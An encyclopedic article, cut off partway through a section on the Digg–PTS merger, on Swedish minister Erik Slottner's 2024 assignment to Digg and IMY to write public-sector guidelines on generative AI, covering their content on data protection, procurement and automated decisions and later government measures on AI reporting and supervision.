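# Erik Slottner and Sweden's guidelines on generative AI for public agencies

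## The government assignment of July 2024

On 4 July 2024 the Swedish government told two of its agencies to write guidelines on generative AI for the public sector: Digg, the Agency for Digital Government, and IMY, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar example. The agencies handed over the guidelines at a launch event in Stockholm on 21 January 2025, according to IMY's *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched* (2025). The guidelines are for staff in state agencies, regions (which run health care) and municipalities (which run schools, elderly care and social services). They are advisory, but they explain some laws that public bodies must follow, above all data protection law.

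Erik Slottner, a Christian Democrat in the centre-right coalition that took office in October 2022, was the minister behind the assignment. He was Minister for Public Administration (Government Offices of Sweden, *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*, 2024) and worked at the Ministry of Finance. His portfolio also covered digitalisation, and he used the title *digitaliseringsminister* in *Integritetsbevarande metoder*, the slides for a press conference about data sharing.

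Digg coordinates and supports digitalisation across the public sector. Its *Redovisning av myndighetens arbete med artificiell intelligens* describes the agency's role as creating what other bodies need in common, such as standards, infrastructure and data sharing. IMY is Sweden's independent data protection authority. It supervises how companies and public bodies follow the GDPR, the EU regulation on handling personal data, and can fine those that break it. The government had thus paired an agency that promotes digital technology in the public sector with one that checks whether it is used lawfully.

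### How the government steers its agencies

Swedish ministries are small, and separate agencies do most of the work of central government. A minister does not run an agency. The Instrument of Government, the constitutional law on how Sweden is governed, requires ministers to decide government business together. Neither they nor parliament may tell an agency how to decide an individual case in which it exercises public authority or applies a law.

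The government can steer agencies in general terms. An ordinance called the instruction lays down an agency's permanent duties. The yearly appropriation directions (*regleringsbrev*) set its funding, goals and reporting duties. A government assignment (*regeringsuppdrag*) adds a defined task, usually with a deadline and a budget. Digg wrote the account of its own AI work because its appropriation directions required one, while the guidelines came out of a government assignment.

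The government made the assignment through a routine procedure at its cabinet meeting of 4 July 2024. Finansdepartementet's *Ärendeförteckning* (2024), the Ministry of Finance's agenda for the meeting, lists six items with Slottner as the presenting minister. Three concerned the continued employment of senior county officials, two gave another agency tasks on private contractors and on corruption, and the last was the AI guidelines. The decision was collective, but it carries Slottner's name because he signed it on the government's behalf. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Assignment to the Swedish Agency for Digital Government and the Swedish Authority*, dates the request to August 2024, but the agenda and the decision both give the July date.

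Regions and municipalities are outside this chain of command. Their own elected assemblies govern them, the government cannot give them assignments, and new duties for them generally require an act of parliament. A cabinet decision could therefore offer them little more than advice. The government could have issued binding rules for its own agencies, but it chose advice there too. This matched how others had handled the technology. Larsson and Ledendal (2022) observed in *AI i offentlig sektor* that AI governance had come to take soft forms, with ethical guidelines from global companies, international bodies and states.

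### What led to the assignment

The government had been trying for some years to get agencies to use AI, largely because of an estimate in an earlier report by the agency Digg. *Främja den offentliga förvaltningens förmåga att använda AI* put the value of full use of AI in Swedish public administration at about SEK 140 billion a year, or some 6 percent of public spending. Digg also cited a labour shortage. The association of municipalities and regions had judged that welfare services would need to recruit 500,000 people by 2026, and Digg wrote that these workers did not exist.

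In June 2021 the government asked Digg, the Tax Agency, the Public Employment Service and the Companies Registration Office to promote the public sector's ability to use AI. They reported on 20 January 2023 in Digg's *Uppdrag att främja offentlig förvaltnings förmåga att använda artificiell intelligens*. The Tax Agency had concentrated on shared infrastructure and the Employment Service on an AI guide, while Digg built a website to hold the results. The Companies Registration Office worked on the Trust Model (*Förtroendemodellen*), a tool public bodies use to assess and document whether their use of AI is responsible. Digg and the national mapping agency had made an earlier version for automated decisions. The four agencies also prepared shared services for translation and transcription, and set up a "policy lab" to test how the EU's AI Act would affect agencies in practice. The Act, then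 still under negotiation, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

Digg and its partners wrote that AI brought clear benefits in single agencies, but nobody coordinated the work across public bodies, so they duplicated work and good results did not spread. Digg and its partners met strong demand for concrete support and written guidance, especially from smaller bodies, and expected the gap between large and small bodies to widen if nothing was done. They recommended a new assignment at about SEK 25 million a year until 2026. It would have covered a common AI infrastructure, further work on the Trust Model and an inquiry into whether public bodies should have to use that model.

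The lack of coordination comes with agency independence, though people disagree about how far the structure is at fault. The government had appointed a commission on AI in December 2023, and it was still at work when the guidelines assignment went out. The commission later drew up a roadmap for the country (AI-kommissionen, 2025). Fackförbundet ST, the largest union in central government, replied in its *Yttrande över AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige* (2025) that the Swedish administrative model is not an obstacle.

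A second assignment followed in 2023. The government told Digg, the eHealth Agency and the National Board of Health and Welfare to support municipalities that wanted to use AI in social services, including through training based on existing examples. The three agencies reported in January 2024. According to the government's later summary, they found a need for more knowledge and continued exchange between municipalities, as well as demand for common solutions, guidelines and recommendations, again to keep municipalities from duplicating work. The government wrote that it had drawn on this experience when it designed the 2024 assignment, which reflects the demand for guidelines.

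In spring 2024, Statskontoret (the Agency for Public Management), which reviews how the state works, published *Myndigheterna och AI*, a study it had undertaken on its own initiative. (On 1 January 2026 Statskontoret merged into another agency, which took over the name, according to the encyclopedia article *Agency for Financial and Public Management*.) The study found that state agencies differed greatly in how far they had come with AI. Statskontoret saw large opportunities for efficiency, legal certainty and better service, but agencies lacked expertise and had trouble managing the risks and thinking strategically. Few had adopted governing documents on AI, and few followed up or evaluated their use of it.

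Statskontoret explained part of the variation among agencies a year after the study, in its *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). Some agencies stressed what AI could do for them, while others pointed to risks and had deliberately gone slowly. An agency without AI in 2024 had therefore not necessarily failed to keep up, and guidelines would help it only if they left room for caution. Several agencies had also asked for clearer steering from the government.

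A survey from the end of 2024 had similar results. In *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?*, a report for the graduates' union Akavia, Birath (2024) found that a little over half of the country's largest agencies used AI and that the rest planned to. The agencies' strategic plans and staff training varied widely.

### What the decision contains

The decision by the Swedish government (*Regeringen*), *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten att ta fram riktlinjer* (2024), is five pages long, and almost two of those pages give reasons. The aim is to promote the "effective, safe and ethical" use of generative AI in public administration, as translated in the OECD database's entry *Guidelines for the use of generative AI in the public administration*, which classes the initiative as non-binding.

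The government wanted the guidelines to support employees of state agencies, municipalities and regions with the legal, security and ethical aspects of using generative AI. It also wanted them to give managers a method for judging whether their organisation should use the technology and, if so, how. The guidelines were also meant to help public bodies benefit from generative AI in ways that favour innovation. The two agencies could add training material or a catalogue of examples if they saw fit.

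The government excluded use in education and research from the assignment and gave no reason. This is a large exclusion for municipalities, which would get guidance for social services and building permits but not for classrooms.

The government required Digg and IMY to hold a dialogue with the public and private bodies concerned, without naming any. One reason was that public bodies use generative AI for very different purposes, and their size affects how much they can do on their own. The other was that some had already written internal guidelines, which the government wanted Digg and IMY to learn from. The two agencies were also to use existing support such as the Trust Model. This gave the model a much weaker role than the four agencies had suggested in 2023, when they wanted someone to examine whether it should be compulsory.

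The guidelines had to be based on existing law, so the assignment did not allow proposals for new rules. They also had to build on the common basic values of central government (*den statliga värdegrunden*), a set of principles drawn mostly from the constitution and administrative law: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect for each person's equal worth, and efficiency and service.

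The government also gave Digg alone the task of training smaller public bodies while the work on the guidelines continued. The training covered AI in general and was to raise basic knowledge, concentrating on measures that would increase the use of AI within the law and the common values. Digg was to start from existing solutions and encourage bodies to share experience. With this task, the government addressed the concern about small municipalities in both earlier assignments.

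Digg could use up to SEK 3 million during 2024, which could also cover IMY's costs. IMY could use up to SEK 700,000, which it had to request from Digg by 1 December. Both sums came from the same item in the state budget, and any unspent money had to be returned by 31 March 2025. The two agencies had to report to the Ministry of Finance by 20 January 2025, which gave them a little over six months, starting with the Swedish summer holidays. The budget was small compared with the SEK 25 million a year that the four agencies had requested. The government took up their request for guidance and training but left out shared infrastructure.

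The decision does not mention updating the guidelines and provides no money for updates after 2024, although generative AI was changing rapidly. It also assigns nobody to find out whether public bodies use the guidelines, even though the government had just cited Statskontoret's finding that few agencies evaluate their work with AI.

### Who decides on data protection, and a text with two aims

Digg was to coordinate the assignment, except for the part on data protection, which IMY was to write and decide "in its capacity as an independent data protection authority". Under the GDPR, national supervisory authorities act with complete independence and take instructions from no one, so the government could ask IMY for guidance, but neither the Ministry of Finance nor Digg could have a say in how IMY interprets the regulation. IMY may also one day investigate an agency that relied on the guidelines,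 and that agency will want to have read the supervisor's own view of the law, not a version negotiated with a body whose task is to spread the technology. Digg's *Riktlinjer för användning av generativ AI och kompetenshöjande insatser* (2025) reports on the assignment, while the data protection part is a separate document with its own case number, IMY's *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025).

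This arrangement protects IMY's independence. It does less to resolve a tension in the assignment as a whole, since a single set of guidelines must both encourage the use of generative AI and guard against its risks. For example, using a chatbot to summarise a case file may save an employee an hour, but the file contains someone's personal data.

The central phrase, to promote effective, safe and ethical use, could mean that there should be more use or that any use should be good. Elsewhere the government wrote more plainly of increasing the application of AI in public administration, and of training that would lead to more use. But it also wrote that the use to be promoted is appropriate and efficient use, and the method for managers starts with the question of whether to use the technology at all, which they can answer with "no".

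In its reasons for the assignment, the government mostly promoted generative AI. It listed what the technology might do, such as answering common questions from the public, summarising large amounts of information and making services more personal, and cited Digg's finding of large gains from full use of AI. It gave the challenges one sentence, naming ethics, data protection and transparency. The finding on gains, the SEK 140 billion estimate, is weaker support than it looks because Digg calculated it for the AI available in 2020, before the chatbots that prompted the guidelines, and assumed that the whole public sector would adopt it. Digg and the three other agencies had also warned in 2023 that the costs of changing systems, together with poor steering and follow-up, often prevent such gains.

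Lundgren's (2025) master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Between Economic Benefits and Ethical Risks*, found a similar imbalance in the policy documents of the 2021 assignment. The documents presented benefits in monetary terms, with little attention to what citizens would gain, and risks as ethical questions about citizens, without considering what those risks might cost. This makes benefits and risks hard to compare, and Lundgren concluded that the assessments fitted an already chosen goal of using more AI. The dissertation does not cover the 2024 decision, which at least gave the privacy regulator IMY a role in writing the guidelines. But the reasons given for that decision follow the same pattern, setting large gains against a short list of ethical and legal concerns.

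To make this weighing easier, Statskontoret recommended in 2025 that agencies not try to use AI everywhere the technology allows, and that they state each project's purpose concretely beforehand so that someone can check the result. The 2024 decision contains no such test and does not rank its aims for cases where they conflict. Where personal data are involved, the GDPR settles much of the matter, because an agency may not set aside a legal duty for the sake of efficiency. The law offers far less guidance on whether a chatbot's summary is good enough to work from, so the managers who were to receive the guidelines would have to judge that for themselves.

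## How the guidelines were written and what they say

Digg and IMY staffed a joint team for the assignment, overseen by a steering group from both agencies. A reference group assisted the team. According to Digg, its members came from SKR (the association of municipalities and regions), the small municipality of Herrljunga, the city of Malmö, Region Halland, the financial supervisor, Statistics Sweden, the trade union confederation LO, the graduates' union Akavia, the research institute RISE and AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI. The team also consulted others, including the courts administration, three universities, UNESCO and four companies with their own generative AI products: Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Amazon's cloud business AWS. Digg lists these contacts but doesn't say what each contributed.

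There was no time to cover everything. The team therefore began with the questions that public bodies asked most often and that the two agencies were best placed to answer:

- Who is responsible for the use of generative AI, for example when something goes wrong?
- On what conditions can public bodies use it to support decisions, for example in casework?
- Are there legal obstacles to using it?
- What ethical problems can arise?
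- How can a public body protect personal data and other information when it uses generative AI?
- How can a public body acquire it?

Digg published the guidelines only on its website because the audience was very broad and AI systems can read and use web text. The version on digg.se is the original, and the agencies make their changes there. Some readers wanted a report they could cite, so IMY also issued its part as a 30-page document on 5 February 2025. The other parts have no fixed edition, so an agency that relies on them would benefit from saving a dated copy.

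The two agencies called the guidelines a first version because they did not have time to write complete and lasting ones. Digg expected them to be most useful to public bodies that had not started using AI or were still exploring it. Digitally mature organisations might find them insufficient. Digg thought this reasonable because the assignment was meant to increase AI use, and the increase should start with those who had not yet begun. The guidelines do not distinguish between state agencies, regions and municipalities or focus on any particular field, such as health care or building permits, so a small municipality still has to work out how the advice applies to its own files.

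### The seven areas

The guidelines cover management and responsibility, ethics, procurement, data protection, information security, copyright and labour law. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish organisation for copyright holders, put their number at 18 in a notice published three days after the launch, *Guidelines for generative AI for government agencies* (2025). Digg's own report mentions only "a number of" main guidelines, so the figure is one outside count of the first version. IMY's July 2025 list of the areas omits copyright, apparently by mistake, since Digg had written the month before that public bodies needed more support on copyright.

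Each guideline has a heading and a short introduction for quick reading, then a longer explanation and sometimes a method to follow. Visitors to the website can sort the guidelines by area.

On management and responsibility, the guidelines repeatedly advise every public body to have an AI policy or something equivalent. Digg argued that an organisation with a policy has also become more competent and better prepared. IMY says the policy should describe how staff may use generative AI, whether and on what conditions they may enter personal data, and how the organisation has made sure that it follows the law. IMY also wants routines for managing risks and regularly auditing the system. Statskontoret had found in 2024 that few agencies had adopted governing documents on AI. In June 2025, Digg's own new AI team still had the task of making sure that Digg had an AI policy in place. Digg later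 reported that it had drawn up a policy and guidelines during 2025–2026.

Digg recommends UNESCO's framework for ethical AI and its accompanying tools. The Trust Model, which the government had told the two agencies to use, serves a related purpose. Public bodies use it to assess themselves, so the result depends on the quality of their answers. Digg has continued to develop the model, partly with a team of students and partly in the Nordic DigiGov Lab, a project with the Norwegian and Finnish digitalisation agencies funded by the Nordic Council of Ministers. The project is meant to produce an upgraded Swedish model and code that the other Nordic countries can use.

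The Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm adapted the guidelines for its teachers in *Considerations for using generative AI*, which gives more practical ethical advice. Education was outside the assignment, but Digg had written that educational bodies could use the general text. KTH advises teachers to first ask what they want to accomplish and whether generative AI is the best way to do it, since a search engine or an existing template may be enough. It also advises them to check the results themselves and be open about having used AI. KTH included advice from the European Commission, so not every point comes from Digg.

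The trade magazine Upphandling24 has summarised Digg's advice on procurement, which it treats as separate guidance alongside the national guidelines. Digg advises public bodies to check first whether their existing services and contracts already offer generative AI. A body that uses Microsoft Teams, for instance, may be able to add Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Digg also advises them to talk to suppliers that are adding such functions to their software and, before signing, to read the terms on fees, how many questions staff can ask in a given time and who holds the rights to the system's output. Starting with existing suppliers saves a small municipality time but ties it more closely to companies it already depends on. Digg expected the EU's interest in digital sovereignty to increase the need for help with procurement.

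The copyright advice is mainly about limiting risk. According to Rättighetsalliansen's summary, a public body should decide what staff may enter into a system, how they may instruct it and how they may use the results. KTH tells its teachers to leave copyrighted material out of their instructions unless they have permission, and to avoid creating images in a specific artist's style.

Information security covers personal data and everything else that a public body needs to protect. Labour law is relevant because AI can change people's jobs, and Swedish employers generally have to negotiate with the unions before making important changes to the work.

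### When the GDPR applies and who is responsible

IMY concluded that public bodies can use generative AI and still follow the GDPR. Its advice covers only the use of existing systems. IMY left out training and fine-tuning models because most public bodies lack the expertise, data and computing resources to do so.

The GDPR applies when an employee enters personal data into a tool. IMY recommends that public bodies also take it into account when no one does, because the model inside a chatbot has often learned personal data during training. An employee's question can bring out this data, on purpose or by accident, and an outsider can attack the system to extract it. The exception is an anonymised system, where the risk of users or outsiders extracting personal data is negligible. IMY bases this on a December 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators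 cooperate.

Under the GDPR, the controller is the body that decides why and how to handle personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a public body uses generative AI for its own tasks, it is normally the controller and the supplier is its processor, and the two must have a processor agreement. If the supplier also handles the data for a purpose of its own, such as improving its model, it becomes a controller too, but an interest in selling the system does not count as such a purpose.

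The public body is normally responsible even when the system handles personal data in a way nobody foresaw. There may be an exception for functions that it has expressly rejected and clearly told the supplier to leave out. This is a heavy responsibility for a customer who cannot look inside the product, so it is important to choose the right system and write clear instructions.

### Efficiency as a legal argument

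Any handling of personal data needs a legal basis. For public bodies this is usually a task in the public interest, laid down in a law, an ordinance or a government decision, and the handling must be necessary for the task. IMY takes the view that a gain in efficiency can be enough to meet this requirement, even though caseworkers managed without generative AI until recently. Efficiency is itself a legal requirement for much of the public sector, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the ordinance on government agencies and the financial rules in the Local Government Act.

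On its own, this argument would justify almost any use of AI that saves time. IMY limits it by requiring clearer, more precise and more foreseeable legal support as the risk to individuals increases. If an employee summarises a public report in which the only personal data are the names of its authors and the responsible decision-makers, a general legal basis is enough, without further analysis. Using large amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, may require specific legislation that lets people foresee the use. Sensitive data always need special legal support. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted this category broadly for technology that can handle large amounts of information, so a public body may need such support even if it does not intend to handle sensitive data.

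IMY illustrates the test with its earlier analysis of a municipality that wanted to use generative AI to handle requests for public documents. It examined a narrow service for masking text and a more extensive one for the whole process. IMY found that the masking service probably had legal support, even where the documents contained sensitive data, but that the extensive one probably did not. The legal grounds were largely the same for both, and IMY reached different conclusions because the risks differed. Even the regulator could only weigh reasons for and against, and most municipalities will have to do this with far less legal expertise.

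### Automated decisions and transfers abroad

The GDPR generally prohibits decisions without human involvement if they have legal effects for a person or significantly affect them. It allows exceptions in national law, and the Swedish government considers that the Administrative Procedure Act, the Local Government Act and some special legislation meet the conditions for such exceptions. An agency that lets generative AI make decisions must still ensure that they are foreseeable and follow the rules, and that neither bias nor invented facts harm anyone. If the agency cannot ensure this, IMY tells it to choose another option, such as a rule-based system.

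A decision signed by a human can still fall under these rules. Citing a December 2023 judgment by the EU Court of Justice, IMY warns that a decision can count as automated if the official relies decisively on what an AI system has produced. The judgment matters for ordinary casework because an official with many files may have little time to question an AI-generated summary or draft.

Many AI services send data to an outside supplier. If the data leave the EU and the European Economic Area, the GDPR sets special conditions. A transfer to the United States may be lawful if the supplier has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and the public body has to check this beforehand.

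### What individuals can ask for

People have a right to know who receives their personal data, including a supplier that acts as a processor, so a public body that starts using generative AI may have to update its privacy policy. People can also ask for a copy of their data, which as a rule includes data in the instructions to an AI system and in its answers. IMY thinks that an instruction may fall under the exception for unfinished text or for notes, provided that the public body has not disclosed it to a third party other than a processor. The exception no longer covers an answer once the public body has registered it or sent it out, though secrecy rules may still apply.

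It is also uncertain how the Swedish principle of public access to official documents applies when agencies use AI. The government appointed an inquiry into this in September 2026, according to Regeringskansliet's *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI* (2026).

Personal data inside the model are harder to deal with because, according to IMY, a public body can hardly find out whose data the developer used for training. The body does not have to inform those people, since that would take a disproportionate effort, but it should publish which systems or models it uses. If someone asks it to correct or erase such data and it cannot, it should explain why and may refer the person to the supplier. In practice, people have a weaker right here than with an ordinary register, where an official can find the entry and change it.

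### Risks, safeguards and impact assessments

IMY wants public bodies to analyse the risks before they introduce a system, monitor them during use and stop any use that turns out to be too risky. The risks it describes include staff trusting the system too much, leaks to outsiders, invented facts and bias. It can also be difficult to know how a system arrived at an answer, so public bodies should consider whether a rule-based system or a small language model under their own control would be enough.

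The safeguards are partly organisational, such as training and human review at important steps, and partly technical, such as encryption, access control and alarms for unusual activity. An organisation can also configure a system not to answer when the probability of a correct answer is too low. It can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up selected documents and bases its answer on them. RAG reduces errors but does not remove them, and it creates another risk because the organisation has to process its documents, including any personal data in them, to make them searchable. IMY also suggests that review is easier if a model sets out its reasoning step by step, but this advice needs some caution because the written steps do not always show how the model reached its answer.

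A public body must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented analysis of risks and countermeasures, if the use is likely to create a high risk for individuals. New technology, large-scale handling of personal data, sensitive data and automated decisions all make an assessment more likely to be needed. IMY does not require one for every use of generative AI.

### Public chatbots and integrated tools

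IMY gives separate advice on two kinds of tool. Publicly available tools are open to anyone online, usually with just an account or subscription. Integrated tools are AI functions built into the office software an organisation already uses, and they often have access to the organisation's documents.

Customers can seldom set requirements for security or for how the supplier handles information when they use a publicly available tool. Some accounts are meant for private individuals and come without a processor agreement. If an employee uses such an account at work and enters personal data, the employer can become the controller and may be in breach of the GDPR. IMY therefore advises employers to forbid such use unless they have approved it and have an agreement. Business versions often include a processor agreement, but on standard terms that the customer can hardly change. A public body that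 cannot follow the GDPR on those terms has to do without the service. Sweden's ministries have since blocked ChatGPT and Claude and require staff to use approved tools, as Jørgenrud reported in *Sverige strammer inn på KI* (2026).

The main danger with an integrated AI tool is that, if too many employees can open one of the organisation's folders, the tool can search it for them and bring up documents they would never have found themselves. IMY advises organisations to map what information they have, where they store it and who can see it before they switch the tool on. Switching it on does not necessarily create a new use of personal data in the legal sense, because the tool may serve the same purpose as the software it is built into. But recording employees' questions and the tool's answers may be a new use, which the organisation must analyse.

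The answers can differ between two versions of an invented example. A municipal caseworker handling an application for home care wants a summary of the file, which contains medical certificates. In the first version, the caseworker pastes the file into a free chatbot through a private account. In the second, the caseworker uses an assistant in the municipality's office software, under a contract that includes a processor agreement. The questions follow IMY's order.

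| Question | Public chatbot, private account | Integrated tool under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR apply? | Yes, the file contains personal data. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Does the use follow the basic principles? | Hardly. The municipality has not approved it, and the supplier may train its model on the file. | It can, if the municipality has approved the purpose and the caseworker includes only what the summary needs. |
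| Who is the controller, and is there a processor? | The municipality may be the controller without knowing it, and it has no processor agreement. | The municipality is the controller and the supplier is its processor. |
| Is there a legal basis? | Very doubtful. Health data need special support, and the lack of control raises the risk. | Perhaps. Efficiency can make the use necessary, but health data still need special support. |
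| Is the decision automated? | Not if the caseworker makes a real assessment. It may be if the summary in practice decides the case. | The same. |
| Do data leave the EU? | Quite possibly, since most suppliers are American, and nobody has checked the conditions. | The municipality can check this before it signs. |
| Can the applicant exercise their rights? | With difficulty. The municipality may not know that the supplier has the data. | More easily. The municipality can name the supplier in its privacy policy and trace the use. |
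| Is the security adequate? | The municipality has no control over it. | It can be, if access rights are in order and the caseworker checks the summary against the file. |

The contract does not settle whether the municipality may use AI on health data, and it does not prevent a summary from leaving out a diagnosis. The municipality would probably also need an impact assessment, since it would be using a new technology to handle sensitive data. In June 2025, Digg had a stricter rule for its own staff, who could not use AI tools on material under secrecy or on sensitive personal data. Under that rule, the caseworker would have had to read the file without either tool.

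### Updates since January 2025

Digg and IMY planned to revise the guidelines throughout 2025 and then evaluate whether to continue. In June 2025 Digg expected new Swedish and EU legislation to require further changes. It also planned to add areas such as sustainability declarations for AI systems and AI's effects on the climate. Digg wrote that public bodies already had a great need for guidance on the AI Act and on how existing rules on secrecy and public documents apply to AI. It had begun training public-sector lawyers in the Act, using the guidelines as support.

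*Guidelines for Generative AI in Public Administration*, an entry in a database at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, records three updates but does not list what each one changed. It cites a version of 13 October 2025, whose summary mentions compliance with EU rules on AI and human oversight of automated decisions. Neither subject is necessarily new, because the first version already took account of legislation that the EU or Sweden had adopted but not yet brought into force, and IMY dealt with automated decisions from the start.

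IMY's February 2025 report contains no specific advice on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can act in other programs. Agents have become much more common since then, and several of the report's general rules apply to them. A public body that lets an agent work in its case system is normally responsible for what the agent does with personal data, even if it did not foresee it, and should give the agent no more access than the employee using it has. If the agent closes a case by itself, the rules on automated decisions may also apply.

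## How Slottner presented the guidelines and what the government asked for next

Digg and IMY handed the guidelines to Slottner at the launch event on 21 January 2025, the day after the assignment fell due. IMY's account of the event gives its own views and does not quote Slottner. TechSverige, the trade association for Swedish technology companies, reprinted a summary of the guidelines in *New year, new opportunities for AI* (2025). In the summary, Digg and IMY urge public bodies to use generative AI where it is faster and better than people, but with great awareness of the rules and risks. The 2024 decision is also weak evidence of Slottner's own views, because he signed it for the government as a whole.

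In April 2025 Slottner visited AI Sweden's office in Linköping. AI Sweden's *AI for societal benefit* (2025) describes three projects discussed during the visit. One aims to let criminal investigators question a language model aloud, as they would a witness, about all the data linked to a crime. Another develops methods for getting AI projects past the testing stage, and the third is a digital assistant that 55 municipalities, regions and agencies were developing together. The article does not give Slottner's opinion of the projects. It quotes only AI Sweden's adviser Niclas Fock, who thought that politicians understood both the value and the difficulties of AI.

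Slottner made his own case for AI in the public sector at a press conference in June 2025. He noted in his slides that public bodies hold a great deal of data, and argued that sharing more of it could lead to more and smarter AI systems, help to fight crime, improve welfare services and give citizens and businesses better service, including a single digital entrance to the public sector. He addressed the risk that sharing could expose personal data or trade secrets, but left out invented facts, bias and staff who trust a system too much, all of which IMY covers in its advice. Because the press conference was about data sharing, these omissions are weak evidence that he thought those risks unimportant.

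The slides do not mention the guidelines, and most of Slottner's examples fall outside them. The Board of Agriculture uses AI to map farmland from satellite images, and the Forest Agency uses it to monitor and manage bark beetles. Only the Pensions Agency's legal assistants, which answer simple questions quickly, appear to use generative AI. Slottner was promoting a much broader use of AI than Digg and IMY had written about.

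### From advice to a duty to report

Around the time of the launch, the government told 25 agencies to report on their work with AI. According to TechSverige, they had to describe how they cooperated with other agencies, what training they had offered their staff and what ethical, legal and security challenges they faced. The government wanted the answers before the summer, and Digg dated its report 2 June 2025. TechSverige credited Slottner for the measure. When the AI Commission launched its roadmap in November 2024, he had promised to act quickly.

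The reporting duty is binding, unlike the guidelines. An agency can disregard the guidelines without explaining why, but it must answer any question in its appropriation directions. Although there is no fine for a superficial answer, the agency has good reason to take the question seriously because the government sets its budget and usually appoints its head.

The duty is also narrow. An agency must describe its work with AI, but it may truthfully answer that it does hardly any. Nothing in TechSverige's description suggests that the government asked whether agencies followed the guidelines. The duty may still lead agencies to the guidelines indirectly, because an agency that must report on its training and legal problems has a reason to look for guidance first. Regions and municipalities have no such reason, because the government cannot give them assignments. The small municipalities that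 Digg most wanted to help therefore received advice and training but did not have to report on their work with AI.

In June 2025 Slottner summed up the agencies' answers in slides for a press conference. The agencies had given efficiency, better decisions and greater accuracy as important reasons for using AI, and they also valued risk management, innovation and better service. Slottner did not summarise the challenges, although the government had asked about them. Slides have to be short, but the selection leans towards benefits, as did the reasons for the 2024 decision.

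The government extended the duty in December 2025. It told more than 100 agencies, in their appropriation directions for 2026, to report how they could increase their capacity to use AI and other new technology through data-driven work (TechSverige, *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas*). Universities also had to report on their AI courses. Slottner presented the assignment with Jessica Rosencrantz, the minister for EU affairs, and both stressed how agencies work with data. TechSverige welcomed the assignment, partly because it expected that better-prepared agencies would find it easier to hire its member companies.

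Sweden has more than 300 state agencies, so the new duty reached perhaps a third of them. In 2025 the government asked what agencies were doing and what they found difficult, but for 2026 it asked how they could do more. The new question is awkward for an agency that has deliberately moved slowly, as Statskontoret had found some did. Such an agency can still give a good answer, because it can increase its capacity to use AI without buying an AI system, for example by training its lawyers or putting its data in order.

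### The data-sharing inquiry and the AI strategy

The main news at Slottner's press conference in June 2025 was an inquiry into privacy-preserving methods for sharing data. The Swedish government prepares much of its legislation through inquiries. It appoints an investigator with written terms of reference, sends the finished report to agencies and organisations for comment, and then decides whether to put a bill to parliament. The process often takes several years.

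Slottner described the methods as "washing" data of information that needs protection, and he gave three examples:

- Anonymisation removes everything that could identify a person, after which the GDPR no longer applies. It is hard to do well, since a rare diagnosis and a postcode can be enough to identify someone.
- Pseudonymisation replaces names and identity numbers with codes. The data are still personal data for anyone who can link the codes back to people.
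- Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. They can still reveal something about a real person if the program that generates them copies its source too closely.

The investigator has to analyse what public bodies need in order to use these methods, and whether one or more agencies should build shared technical services for them. The investigator must also propose a way to advise public bodies and draft any necessary legislation. Slottner's slides do not give a deadline. He pointed out that the government was going further than the AI Commission, which had asked for research into the methods. The inquiry also goes further than the guidelines could, since Digg and IMY had to keep to existing law.

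Slottner announced on the same occasion that Statistics Sweden would measure how companies use AI and develop better indicators for different industries. According to the slides, the government needed such figures to follow up its reforms. The figures will cover companies, so they will not show whether public bodies use the guidelines.

A national AI strategy followed in February 2026. On 19 February, the government told Digg and the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) to support the strategy (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen*, 2026). The assignment came from Slottner's ministry. The two agencies must submit a joint report by 28 February every year from 2027 to 2030. Under the government's plans, Digg will no longer exist by the time the first report is due.

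### Supervision under the AI Act and public access to documents

On 12 June 2026 the government named five agencies as Sweden's national competent authorities under the AI Act, according to Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026). They are PTS, IMY, the financial supervisor, the Medical Products Agency and Swedac, the national accreditation body. The Act requires every EU country to have authorities that supervise AI systems and authorities that approve the organisations that test and certify them. Unlike a reporting assignment, this role has no end date.

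The Act applies to regions and municipalities as well as state agencies, because EU regulations bind them directly. A municipality that uses AI to help decide who receives a benefit may therefore have legal duties under the Act, whether or not it follows the guidelines. IMY now has supervisory roles relevant to such a municipality under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

The government opened the inquiry into AI and public access to official documents on 3 September 2026, ten days before the parliamentary election. The terms of reference, Regeringskansliet's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), also cover external cloud services.

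In Sweden anyone can ask to see an official document. As a rule, a document is official if an agency holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. These conditions are hard to apply to chatbot conversations. An official may try ten instructions before getting a usable draft, and it is unclear whether a journalist could request the nine failed attempts. If only an outside supplier stores the conversation, it may also be unclear whether the agency holds it. Until the investigator reports and any new rules take effect, agencies have to apply the existing law.

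Slottner was still a minister when the government took these two decisions, but it is less clear that he was responsible for either. The five AI Act authorities belong to different ministries, and the Ministry of Justice normally handles the law on public access. His role is much clearer in the reporting duties and the data-sharing inquiry, which he presented himself.

### The merger of Digg and PTS

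The government began planning for the end of Digg before the agency had finished the guidelines. On 5 December 2024, less than seven weeks before the launch, it asked Digg and PTS to propose how PTS could take over Digg's tasks (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att lämna förslag på organisationsförändring*, 2024). PTS supervises telecommunications and postal services, among other things. The agencies could also suggest other ways of combining their work, and they had to analyse the consequences.

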